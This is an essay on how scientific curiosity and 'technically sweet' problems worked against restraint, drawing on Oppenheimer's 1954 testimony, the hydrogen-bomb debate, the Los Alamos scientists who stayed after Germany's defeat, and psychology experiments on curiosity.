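# Scientific curiosity and "technically sweet" problems as pressures against restraint

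## What did Oppenheimer mean by "technically sweet"?

Scientists sometimes continue research that they think could do great harm. Money, rank, patriotism and fear of a rival are some of the reasons. Another may be that a problem is so interesting, and its solution so near, that people want to solve it regardless of how the answer is used. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the United States developed the first atomic bombs, described such things as "technically sweet". Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has since used the same idea to explain his own work.

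A technically sweet problem is one whose solution is elegant and within reach, so that working on it is attractive whatever its uses. Psychologists would class this attraction as intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because the work itself is interesting, not for pay, rank or another goal. Restraint means declining, delaying or limiting research that one could do, or keeping it secret, because it might lead to harm. Restraint is especially awkward in dual-use research, whose results can be used for both good and harm, because holding back also gives up the benefits.

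Oppenheimer used the phrase twice in one week of April 1954, both times under oath. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, had suspended his access to secret information the previous December, and a three-man board was hearing evidence on whether to restore it. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), an abridged edition of the transcript, traces the affair to a letter in which a former congressional aide, William Borden, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The case against him was based on his old Communist friends and relatives and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

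Oppenheimer had chaired a committee that advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and on 13 April his own lawyer was questioning him about that opposition. Oppenheimer said that people who see something "technically sweet" will "go ahead and do it", and that they put off the debate over its use until the technical work has succeeded. He said the atomic bomb had gone that way, and he did not think anybody had opposed making it. He could not well imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by early 1951.

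Three days later the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked Oppenheimer about his moral scruples, supposing that they had grown as the weapon became more practicable. Oppenheimer said he thought the opposite was true, at least about developing the bomb. He called the 1949 programme "a tortured thing" of doubtful technical sense, so one could also argue that one did not want the bomb even if one could have it. He said the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and humane problem of what to do with the bomb once one had it.

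### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1951

A hydrogen bomb draws energy from the fusion of light nuclei and needs an atomic bomb to start the reaction. American physicists had discussed one since 1942. The matter became pressing after the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949 and several scientists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, pushed for a rapid effort to build what they called the Super. The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present endorsed the proposal.

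They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They also noted that its explosive power had no inherent limit and that they could foresee no use for it outside war. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, signed an annex with the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

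The same report gives an example of dual-use research. The committee wanted new reactors to produce neutrons, partly for a nuclear fuel with civil as well as military uses. Those reactors could also make tritium, the scarce form of hydrogen that the Super seemed to need. The members still recommended the reactors, but a majority asked the Commission to tell its contractors that they were not intended as a step towards the Super.

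The commissioners wrote to the president that the Commission could not settle the matter itself, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. President Harry Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the country would try to develop the bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes what happened next. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. On 10 March Truman secretly approved preparations for production, although nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work. War broke out in Korea in June, and Chinese troops joined it five months later.

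The technical work, meanwhile, went badly. Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, told Congress in November 1950 that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary atomic bombs. Then, early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a new way to use an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen fuel, which immediately removed many of the technical obstacles.

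In June the Commission gathered the leading weapons scientists at Princeton, with Oppenheimer presiding. Dean testified that everyone there was enthusiastic by the end of the second day, and that Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". The first full-scale test followed in November 1952.

### Three claims in one remark

Oppenheimer made three claims on 13 April that people usually take together, though any one could be true and the others false. The first is that elegant problems attract the people able to solve them. The second is that the debate over a technology comes after the technology. The third is that scientists built the atomic bomb in this way.

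"Sweet" covers both elegance and feasibility. Elegance makes a problem pleasant to work on but has no bearing on whether anyone should work on it. Feasibility is relevant to that decision because if a weapon turns out to be easy to make, a rival can probably make it too, which weakens the case for renouncing it unilaterally. The 1951 hydrogen bomb design was both elegant and feasible. A physicist who changed his mind that spring might have been responding to the beauty of the solution, to the likelihood that Soviet physicists would find it, or to both, and would not necessarily have known which.

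Oppenheimer also gave the second explanation, on the same day as the famous remark. In Polenberg's transcript, he says that if the committee had had the technical insight he now had, it would have thought it "almost hopeless to keep this resource out of the enemy hands" and should then have recommended going ahead at full steam. This is a respectable strategic argument, and it doesn't depend on the problem being technically sweet.

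Oppenheimer's remark also differs from the arguments other people made for the bomb. Galison and Bernstein find three kinds of "technological imperative" in the debate. In the abstract version, science by its nature follows a line of inquiry wherever it leads, and nobody can stop it. In the political version, scientists have a duty to find out what is possible, and the elected government decides what to do with it. In the competitive version, one of two hostile powers was bound to build a bomb that could be built, so American scientists had to make sure theirs did so first. Teller relied on the first two in 1950, when he called physicists back to the weapons laboratories and told them that it was not for scientists to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. All three are attempts to justify the work, or at least excuse it, whereas Oppenheimer was describing how scientists behave, and one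 can accept his description as accurate while deploring that behavior.

Oppenheimer's claim that people argue about what to do only after the technical success holds up worst, because the hydrogen bomb contradicts it. In October 1949, well before anyone knew how to build the weapon, eight advisers debated it, partly on moral grounds, with Oppenheimer presiding. He told the board that they had based their recommendation on their dislike of the weapon, not on a lack of feasibility.

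The success did not end the argument. In 1952, when the new design was more than a year old, Oppenheimer was still arguing about whether to go through with it. He sat on a State Department panel that year with Vannevar Bush, who had run American weapons research during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA. The panel tried to prevent the first full-scale test because it believed that nobody could develop the bomb without testing and that a ban might still be possible. It found no support in Washington.

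On 16 April, Oppenheimer said "You could not argue about *that*" straight after explaining that in 1949 one could argue that the programme made little technical sense, so "that" may well mean only the technical merits. On this reading, he was saying that the moral objection had relied on a technical one and was weaker once the technical objection had gone. This is a more modest claim than the one people usually quote him for, that a beautiful design silences conscience. I think it is also more interesting, because it suggests that people who doubt whether a thing should be made can rely on doubts about whether it will work.

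Oppenheimer's historical claim is about Los Alamos, and Galison and Bernstein largely agree with him on the facts. Virtually no scientist challenged the making of the atomic bomb before the defeat of Germany, and the project's scientists began to raise questions only shortly before Hiroshima. Those facts do not establish that the appeal of the physics delayed the debate. The project began in fear of a German bomb, and scientists who believed they were in a race with Hitler may have put off the debate for that reason, even if they did not find the physics sweet.

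### How far to trust the witness

Oppenheimer said all this in his own defence, and what he most needed to defend was his record on the hydrogen bomb. Borden had cited Oppenheimer's opposition to it as a ground for suspicion. The chemist Harold Urey had told Truman that Oppenheimer obstructed the programme even after the president had decided on it, and Teller had told the FBI in 1952 that he was still trying to block it. All eight hostile witnesses at the hearing had supported the bomb in 1949. When scientists issued statements on the case that June, most addressed the charge that he had lacked "enthusiasm" for the project, according to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter.

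A man in that position gains something by professing enthusiasm, and more by attributing his change of mind to physics, because a technical explanation draws attention away from his politics. The written record left Oppenheimer little room to play down his 1949 advice. In an exchange that appears in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the Commission's counsel, Roger Robb, read him the sentence about never producing a super bomb and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. "No," he answered. "It opposed the program." He could still say that his opposition had ended as soon as there was something worth building.

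The sceptical reading has support beyond Oppenheimer's interest in the outcome. Other events, several of them earlier than the new design, explain much of what happened between 1949 and 1951. Oppenheimer testified that after its report of October 1949 his committee never again mentioned the moral and political issues in its advice on the bomb, and never questioned the decisions it was working under. President Truman's order, which came more than a year before the new design, is enough to explain that silence. Fermi went to work on the bomb after Truman's decision, while his own calculations were showing how poor its prospects were. Hans Bethe, who had refused to take part, agreed to consult after the Korean War broke out, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

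Oppenheimer's longer record supports the same conclusion. He backed work on the Super during the war, turned against it after Hiroshima, and reluctantly supported it again in 1947 as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. He opposed it in October 1949 and accepted it in 1951. Only the last of these changes coincided with a technical breakthrough. Even his opposition in 1949 was less complete than the annex suggests. A week before the committee met, he wrote to James Conant, a fellow member, "It would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon." He told Conant he worried instead that the country might commit itself to the bomb as the way to save the peace.

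There are good reasons to doubt that Oppenheimer made the remark only to protect himself. It is unflattering, since it describes him setting aside a grave moral objection because someone had found a clever design, and it gave Gray an opening to ask how deep his scruples had ever gone. Oppenheimer also gave a safer explanation the same day, the strategic one about keeping the weapon out of enemy hands, and he could have relied on that alone.

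Others also described his enthusiasm in 1951. Dean was a friendly witness, so his account of the Princeton meeting deserves some discount. But Teller, whose testimony may have damaged Oppenheimer more than anyone else's, also reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported this new approach". Ulam remembered that a year earlier, Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties" with the old design.

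Perhaps the best evidence that the design itself mattered is when other scientists became interested. In March 1950, after the Soviet test and the president's announcement, the director of Los Alamos, Norris Bradbury, was still complaining of an "absence of enthusiasm" among leading physicists. The Korean War brought in some of the holdouts but did not end the shortage. On 12 April 1951, about a week after Teller wrote up the new design, the physicist John Wheeler told Lawrence in a letter that he was dismayed by how few theorists were doing the work. By Dean's account, the bickering stopped at the Princeton meeting two months later. Galison and Bernstein call the new idea the real turning point for most of the scientists, and they judge that some found the well-designed bomb attractive "for purely technical reasons".

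Both readings may be partly right. Orders and war largely explain why the opponents stopped opposing the bomb, but they explain less well why tired and quarrelsome experts became eager in two days. The new design explains that better, though it leaves unclear how much of the eagerness came from the design's elegance and how much from relief at finally having a bomb that might work before the Soviet one did.

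A reason, as I use the word here, is a consideration that moves a person to act, while a rationalization is a justification offered, often sincerely, for conduct that has another cause. If Oppenheimer accepted the bomb because an easy design meant that the Soviet Union would soon have one, then the strategic argument was his reason. If he accepted it because the design appealed to him, and thought of the strategic argument afterwards, then the argument was a rationalization, even if it was sound.

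Another possibility consistent with his testimony is that Oppenheimer gave way in 1950 because he had lost the political fight, but by 1954 had come to remember doing so because the physics was good. In that case, the talk of sweetness would itself be the rationalization. The testimony is poor evidence for deciding between these explanations, because he gave it three years after the event, with his career at stake.

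Oppenheimer said the board could ask the other members of his committee whether a better design would have changed their advice in 1949. He expected that some would agree with him and some would not.

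## Why did the bomb physicists keep working once Germany was no longer a threat?

Fear of a German bomb and the appeal of the technically sweet physics could equally explain why debate at Los Alamos came so late. That fear disappeared in the last months of the war but the work continued, so those months are the best natural test of what kept the physicists working. Anyone who was there only because of Germany should have left, slowed down, or at least asked colleagues why they were continuing.

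### The end of the German threat

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the bomb, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission into Europe to find out how far German physicists had got. By November 1944, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded from documents found at Strasbourg that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Goudsmit later pointed out, in a passage reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, that this was eight months before the first American test.

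Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

The physicists probably had less than eight months to reconsider, because most of them did not know what Goudsmit knew. Groves's biographer Stan Norris says, in a comment on the historian Wellerstein's blog post *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. Germany's surrender is a safer starting date, since nobody could have hidden it from them, and it came just under ten weeks before the test.

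The physicists don't seem to have reconsidered their work in the weeks after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer's younger brother, Frank, was a physicist who helped prepare the test site. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's transcript of the 1981 documentary *Day After Trinity*, he recalls that most of the fervour for the bomb had come from hatred of fascism, but when Germany fell "nobody slowed up one little bit".

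Germany's defeat is an imperfect test of the physicists' motives, however, because Germany was never the only official target. The physicist Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites May 1943 minutes in which the project's military committee already favoured dropping the first bomb on a concentration of Japanese ships. On 27 March 1945 the under-secretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves had heard of nobody, and noted that flinching would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race for the bomb but not "the necessity for going ahead".

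Once Germany was no longer a threat, the scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Hitler lost their reason for building the bomb, while the project's leaders still had theirs. The war with Japan continued, but the scientists knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb of its own.

### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who came to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he says that he thought of the bomb in February 1939 but tried to put it out of his mind because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. Germany's conquest of Poland persuaded him to work on the bomb, but only to prevent its use. He reasoned that if Hitler had one too, the threat of retaliation might deter him from using it.

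Rotblat's reason for building a weapon was unusually precise, and it no longer applied once Germany turned out to have no bomb. A physicist who had joined simply to help win the war still had a reason to continue, because the war was not over. Rotblat and his colleagues may have acted differently partly because of how each had put the reason to himself at the start.

Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon doubted that the Germans could match the enormous effort he saw there. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his article "Leaving the Bomb Project" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of August 1985, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March, where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. He also sometimes discussed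 with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr the nuclear arms race that Bohr foresaw between East and West.

Rotblat stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut to the bomb. In October 1944, Chadwick told him that intelligence had found the Germans were not working on one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, conducted by the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989. Rotblat then asked to leave.

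Rotblat had trouble leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier that described him as a spy who planned to return to England and then parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could refute it because the agents had given dates for conversations that never happened. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was going. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box containing all his research notes and letters had vanished from the train between Washington and New York.

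In his article, Rotblat then asks why others who had joined because of Germany did not leave too. The reason they gave him most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to find out whether the calculations and predictions would come true, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the war was over, because they accepted that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would hurt their careers.

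Rotblat adds that all these people were a minority, the scientists with a social conscience. The majority, he writes, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work. So curiosity was the most common reason among those who felt they needed one. The rest may have been fascinated by the work or may simply have been doing a job.

The minority's curiosity closely fits Oppenheimer's description, including the order of events, with the test first and the argument second. Specifically, these scientists wanted to see a prediction confirmed, and only an explosion could do that. The outcome was uncertain enough to be interesting. According to the documentary, in the betting pool before Trinity, Edward Teller bet a dollar on a blast equal to 45,000 tons of TNT, while Robert Oppenheimer bet on 3,000.

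In 1998 Rotblat described his colleagues' motive a little differently, saying they felt that, "having gone so far", they would like to see whether the theory worked in practice. That sounds like reluctance to abandon a long effort as much as curiosity, and people who have spent two years on something may well be unable to tell the two apart.

Rotblat was also badly placed to know why anyone stayed in the summer of 1945. He had left months earlier, and he could not discuss the subject once he had announced that he was leaving. His information came from conversations before that announcement, when most of his colleagues were still unsure whether Germany was a threat, and from conversations long afterwards. He does not say how many people were in any of the groups.

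### Doubts about Rotblat's story

Historians have questioned parts of Rotblat's account of himself. Wellerstein's post reports a talk by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argued that Rotblat was pushed out rather than simply leaving. Rotblat had refused British citizenship because he meant to go home to Poland. Groves had let him in only as an exception, because he did not want people carrying bomb secrets around the world after the war.

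In December 1944, French scientists attached to the project in Canada wanted to visit their former chief in Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. This caused a dispute between Washington and London. According to Brown, Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing the non-British members from the British team.

Rotblat had given some warning of this in a note to his story, where he wrote that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" and that leaving them out did not make them unimportant. Brown also pointed out that for some years after the war Rotblat continued to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British atomic programme.

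Rotblat's account of the dinner with Groves is also weak. He told Sherwin that he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944, but Norris found an entry for him in Groves's appointment book for 25 February, when he was in Washington on his way there. Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March, so the dinner could still have happened, but Rotblat then stayed for eight more months. He also changed his report of what Groves said. In 1985 he had Groves describing the subduing of the Soviets as the real purpose of the bomb, and in 1989 as one purpose among others, which would have been much less of a betrayal. Norris suspects that Rotblat left more because of the news about Germany than because of the remark, and Rotblat's later interviews support this.

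This shows that Rotblat, though scrupulous, simplified his account of his own motives over forty years, and his account of other people's motives is unlikely to have been more accurate. It doesn't show that his moral objection was false, and Wellerstein, who reports the doubts, thinks Rotblat's ethical convictions are obvious.

### The people who stayed

Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, had been a pacifist before the war. In the documentary he says he would like to think that he took stock and walked away when Germany was defeated, but he stayed, and he cannot understand why. Leaving "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who left or suggested it. He compares himself and his colleagues to automatons programmed to do one thing.

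Wilson said this four years before Rotblat published his story. Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would not get the bomb. Because of the order of silence, his colleagues thought he had left because he missed his wife. Scientists at Los Alamos may not have considered leaving partly because the security officers had kept Rotblat's reason from them.

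Wilson did, however, raise the question of whether to continue. Early in 1945 he put up notices for a meeting on the "impact of the gadget", meaning the bomb. In the film he says 30 to 50 people came. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson’s Interview*, from 1982, he recalls perhaps twenty and dates the meeting to some time between January and April. Both accounts say that Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of holding it. In the 1982 version, Oppenheimer warned him of trouble with the security officers, but then came anyway and dominated the discussion.

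Those present asked why they were still making a bomb when the European war was nearly won. Oppenheimer answered that the nations were about to meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and that it would be better for them to do so knowing that the bomb existed. Wilson and his friends also suspected that the military would keep the bomb secret after the war unless someone had demonstrated it dramatically. They all agreed to go back to the laboratory and work as hard as they could.

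It was a decent argument, but it applied only until the United Nations was set up. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April and delegates signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the Trinity test. So the second reason for finishing the bomb had also expired, at least in the form the meeting had accepted, and again nobody seems to have stopped. By 1982 Wilson was calling it a "rationalization". It is reasonable to suspect that of a justification that changes whenever events overtake it, though people can also have several good reasons and mention only the most pressing.

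In 1982 an interviewer suggested the "technically sweet" explanation to Wilson, asking whether people had begun to raise questions or whether it was "just too much fun to do it". Wilson didn't respond to that suggestion. He talked about Bohr, whom he called almost the conscience of the project, and then about the meeting. In the film he puts more emphasis on patriotism and exhaustion. He says he worked almost every night, weekends included, until he nearly dropped, then went home to sleep a little and came back. In the push towards the test, he found it very hard "to stop and think".

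Richard Feynman was in his twenties when he ran a group that did calculations at Los Alamos. His 1975 lecture *Los Alamos From Below* describes the celebrations after the Trinity test, when he sat on the end of a jeep beating drums while Robert Wilson moped. "It's a terrible thing that we made," Wilson told him. Feynman replied that Wilson had got them all into it. He explains that you start for a good reason, then you work very hard and it is a pleasure and an excitement, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop."

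Feynman was harder on himself in a BBC interview broadcast in 1981. He said he had started the work because the Germans were a danger and then, immorally in his view, forgot that this was his reason. When Germany fell, it never occurred to him to reconsider.

Feynman's lecture also describes something close to an experiment. The Army had sent clever young men straight from high school to Los Alamos to run punched-card machines, without telling them what the work was for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them the purpose of the calculations, they finished nine in three months, working nights without supervision and inventing better methods.

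Feynman thought his team had improved entirely because he told them what their work was for. But they had also gained a new boss, Feynman himself, and learned to run several problems at once. His explanation also showed them both that they were fighting a war and that their numbers meant something. Because the work gained a purpose and became interesting at the same time, it is hard to say which kept anyone at Los Alamos going.

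Feynman had taken over the group because his predecessor, Stanley Frankel, had caught what Feynman calls the computer disease. Frankel spent his time working out how to make one machine print a whole table of arctangents automatically. The laboratory already had such tables, and meanwhile the bomb calculations went slowly. This is the purest case of intrinsic motivation in these recollections, and it delayed the bomb. A fascinating problem attracts people whether or not their employer wants it solved, and Los Alamos needed deadlines and supervision to keep its scientists' curiosity on the weapon.

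Frank Oppenheimer comes closest to a full explanation. He denies that people kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945 because they understood the bomb's importance against Japan, which contradicts what some colleagues told Rotblat. "The machinery had caught us in its trap," he says, and they were anxious to make the bomb work.

### The other laboratory

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago worked under the same Army and in the same war as those at Los Alamos, but they had largely solved their main problems by 1944, and their pace had slackened. Byers describes how they began to talk about the post-war world. The younger ones organised seminars despite Army orders to meet only in twos and threes. On 11 June 1945 a committee under James Franck completed a report that urged the government not to make an unannounced attack on Japan,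 and to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area first. Some of the scientists had even discussed forgoing a test.

Patriotism and secrecy were present at both Chicago and Los Alamos, so they alone can't explain why there was less debate at Los Alamos. The obvious difference is that scientists at Los Alamos still had an unsolved problem and a deadline. That fits Oppenheimer's account of technical sweetness, but it fits overwork just as well, because busy people have less time for debate.

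The comparison has other weaknesses. Chicago had Leo Szilard, who had worried about the bomb's consequences for longer than almost anyone, while Los Alamos had a director who steered discussion back to work. The two places were also in contact, since Wilson travelled to Chicago about once a month as a courier and brought back news of its debates. The Franck committee opposed a particular use of the bomb, but its members were willing to see the weapon finished.

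### Dyson's glitter and Sakharov's stars

In the second part of the documentary *The Day after Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the British-born physicist Freeman Dyson speaks of the "glitter of nuclear weapons", which he had felt himself and thought irresistible "if you come to them as a scientist". Dyson did not work at Los Alamos during the war and met its young veterans only afterwards, so his account is not firsthand evidence of why they stayed in 1945.

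Dyson was also describing the appeal of power, which is different from curiosity. He spoke of holding in one's hands the energy that fuels the stars and lifting a million tons of rock into the sky, and he called this an illusion of limitless power and a kind of technical arrogance. The first explosion answers the question of whether a bomb will work, but people who enjoy the power may still want a bigger one. The glitter Dyson described may therefore explain more about the hydrogen bomb than about Trinity.

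Andrei Sakharov, who did as much as anyone to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, felt the same attraction but denied that it was decisive. He joined the work in 1948, in a group under the physicist Igor Tamm. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he calls the physics of nuclear explosions a paradise for a theorist, and like Dyson he thinks of the stars, whose source of energy he was working out at his desk. But he says he could easily have found another physics problem to amuse him, and that his belief that the work was essential mattered most. He thought the world would be safer if the Soviet Union could balance American power, and he saw himself as a soldier in a scientific war.

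Sakharov's account is a useful check on the American recollections because it describes a similar mixture of motives under very different politics. His argument that he could have enjoyed himself elsewhere shows that curiosity does not explain why he chose the bomb over other physics. But curiosity may still explain why he then worked so hard on it and was slow to question it.

Another calculation changed his mind, at least partly. In 1957 he estimated how many people the fallout from atmospheric tests would harm, assuming that no dose of radiation is entirely safe. His estimate was about 10,000 victims per megaton, spread over thousands of years. Tests up to then had totaled about 50 megatons, which implied about half a million victims, almost none of whom could ever be identified.

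Sakharov published the work in 1958 and spent the next few years trying to stop the tests, both through colleagues and by appealing directly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who told him to leave politics to the politicians. He still helped to design the bomb of about 50 megatons that the Soviet Union exploded in October 1961, the largest in history. He kept his post in the weapons programme until 1968, when he lost it after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom appeared abroad. He had continued the weapons work while opposing the tests it led to because he still believed in the balance.

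### Two who never joined

Not everyone found the bomb's scientific appeal irresistible. Lise Meitner and her nephew, Otto Frisch, had worked out how a uranium nucleus splits, so she had as much reason as almost anyone to be curious about what would follow. In 1943 the British asked her to join their team for Los Alamos. She was a refugee in Stockholm with poor equipment and little company, and going would have reunited her with Frisch and other friends, but she refused to have anything to do with a bomb.

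Franco Rasetti, one of Enrico Fermi's closest collaborators in Rome, was teaching in Quebec when the British and Canadian project asked him to join. He also refused on moral grounds, and later spent much of his time studying fossils and plants.

Both of them turned the work down while Germany was still a threat, which was harder to justify than leaving in May 1945 would have been. But they had been asked to join, so they had to make a decision, and they made it before they had a team, an apparatus or a test date. In May 1945 nobody asked the physicists at Los Alamos whether they wanted to join a project to build an atomic bomb for use against Japan, and they could continue without deciding anything. By his own account, Feynman never reconsidered whether he should work on the bomb after he had joined.

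Two refusals and one departure are too few to establish a rule, especially since other physicists may have turned down an invitation without leaving a record. But these cases suggest that the timing of the physicists' choice mattered more than how strongly the work attracted them.

### How much curiosity explains

The project did not depend on the physicists' curiosity. The Army had decided to go ahead, and planners expected a massive loss of life in the invasion of Japan, which was due to begin on 1 November. Even if the physicists had found the last ten weeks dull, loyalty to their colleagues and to the soldiers in the Pacific would probably have kept enough of them working.

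Curiosity better explains why the physicists thought so little about what they were doing. Feynman and Frank Oppenheimer describe being so eager for the bomb to work that they did not think of the consequences. They do not describe weighing those consequences against the pleasure of the work and choosing the pleasure. In this respect, an interesting problem acts much like a deadline or a lack of sleep, and the people at Los Alamos had all three at once.

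The questions should then have returned as soon as the problem was solved, and they did. Wilson was already miserable while the others were celebrating the Trinity test. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical physicists, recalls in the documentary that the first reaction to the use of the bomb was fulfilment, the second was shock at what they had done, and the third was that it should not happen again. Wilson gave up his security clearance at the end of the war and never worked on weapons again. But in the same few weeks the rush ended, the war ended and the first news of the dead arrived, and any of these could also have prompted the questions.

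These recollections date from thirty to more than fifty years after the event, when every witness knew about Hiroshima and the arms race. Citing curiosity may have made them look good, because it is a virtue in a scientist, or bad, because it is a poor excuse. Curiosity was the reason Rotblat had heard most often, but he was more worried by war, which he thought makes people abandon their morality. Forty years after he left Los Alamos, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently another time.

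## How strong is curiosity when people know that satisfying it may do harm?

The physicists at Los Alamos explained their choices decades later, when nobody could check their motives. Psychologists can watch people choose in experiments that make them curious about something, attach an unpleasant consequence to finding out, and count how many find out anyway. The consequences are mild, usually a small shock or an ugly picture, but the participants are not also under the pressure of war or exhausted from work.

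### Why a nearly finished puzzle attracts

In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) proposed that curiosity is a form of deprivation people feel when they notice a gap in what they know. He argued that earlier theories had not explained why curiosity is intense but brief, why people act on it impulsively, and why the answer tends to disappoint them.

Golman and Loewenstein argue in *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* that curiosity starts with a question. People who have never wondered how a magic trick works do not feel deprived of the answer. In their account, once people ask, the question works much like a goal, and failing to answer it can torment them and make them try harder.

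The information gap is the distance people feel between what they know and what they want to know. They usually want to know things they could find out. Boris Smus, in his reading notes on Loewenstein's article, compares this to wealth, where people rarely measure themselves against the unattainable. A hopeless problem should therefore arouse little curiosity, which may be why Oppenheimer used "sweet" to mean feasible as well as elegant.

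Surprisingly, learning more can make the deprivation worse, according to the theory. For example, one copy of a jigsaw might be missing ten pieces and another only one. Loewenstein measured knowledge in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If each missing piece is equally likely to show any of eight patterns, whatever the other pieces show, identifying it takes three bits. The first jigsaw therefore lacks thirty bits and the second lacks three.

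Loewenstein's theory implies that curiosity does not simply grow with ignorance, and that a jigsaw missing one piece should attract people more than a jigsaw missing ten. When ten pieces are missing, people still mostly notice the pieces that are in place, but when only one is missing, they notice the hole. The next piece also achieves more when it is the only one missing, because it closes the whole gap rather than a tenth of it.

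Loewenstein expected a similar difference between problems that a single insight would solve and problems that people solve gradually. In one experiment, people could uncover the squares of a grid on a computer screen, and they uncovered more when the squares together hid one animal than when each square hid a different one.

In experiments with questions, curiosity peaked when people had a good guess but weren't quite sure, according to Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know*. It falls as people become sure of the answer, because they have less left to find out. People also overwhelmingly want to see an answer that is on the tip of their tongue, even if they have just given it correctly.

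If research problems work the same way, scientists should feel the strongest pull shortly before they succeed, when they can see what is missing and expect to find it but might still be wrong. This is an inference from quizzes and picture grids. If it holds, scientists would find it hardest to stop when a project is nearly finished, which is also when they can usually judge its dangers best, because they know what it will do. The enthusiasm after the hydrogen bomb breakthrough of 1951 fits this pattern, though it may have had other causes. People are also reluctant to waste years of work, and that reluctance should be greatest at the same point.

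Arguing about a subject may also make people more curious about it. In an experiment mentioned in Smus's notes, 45% of students in groups designed to encourage controversy gave up their recess to watch a film, compared with 18% in groups designed to encourage consensus. A public argument over whether to pursue a dangerous line of research could therefore attract some people to it.

### Pens, fingernails and cockroaches

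Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, directly tested whether people will follow their curiosity when they expect to suffer for it, which the evidence above doesn't show. They brought 54 students to a laboratory, showed them ten pens supposedly left over from an earlier experiment, and told them they could click the pens to kill time until the real task began. Some of the pens gave an electric shock, which Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?* puts at 60 volts.

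Half of the students knew what each pen would do, because the five that gave a shock had red stickers and the five harmless ones had green stickers. The other half saw ten yellow stickers and knew only that some of the pens had batteries. The students who didn't know clicked about five pens on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*. Those who did know clicked about three, one green and two red.

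The students clicked more red pens than green ones even though they knew that a red pen would shock them, so uncertainty about the outcome cannot have been their only motive. They may have been bored or wondered what the shock felt like.

The clicks on red pens also make the main result less dramatic. Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* says that half of the pens were live, so five clicks on yellow pens would have given about two and a half shocks. The students who knew which pens were live took about two. By these rounded averages, uncertainty made people click many more pens but added only about half a shock per person.

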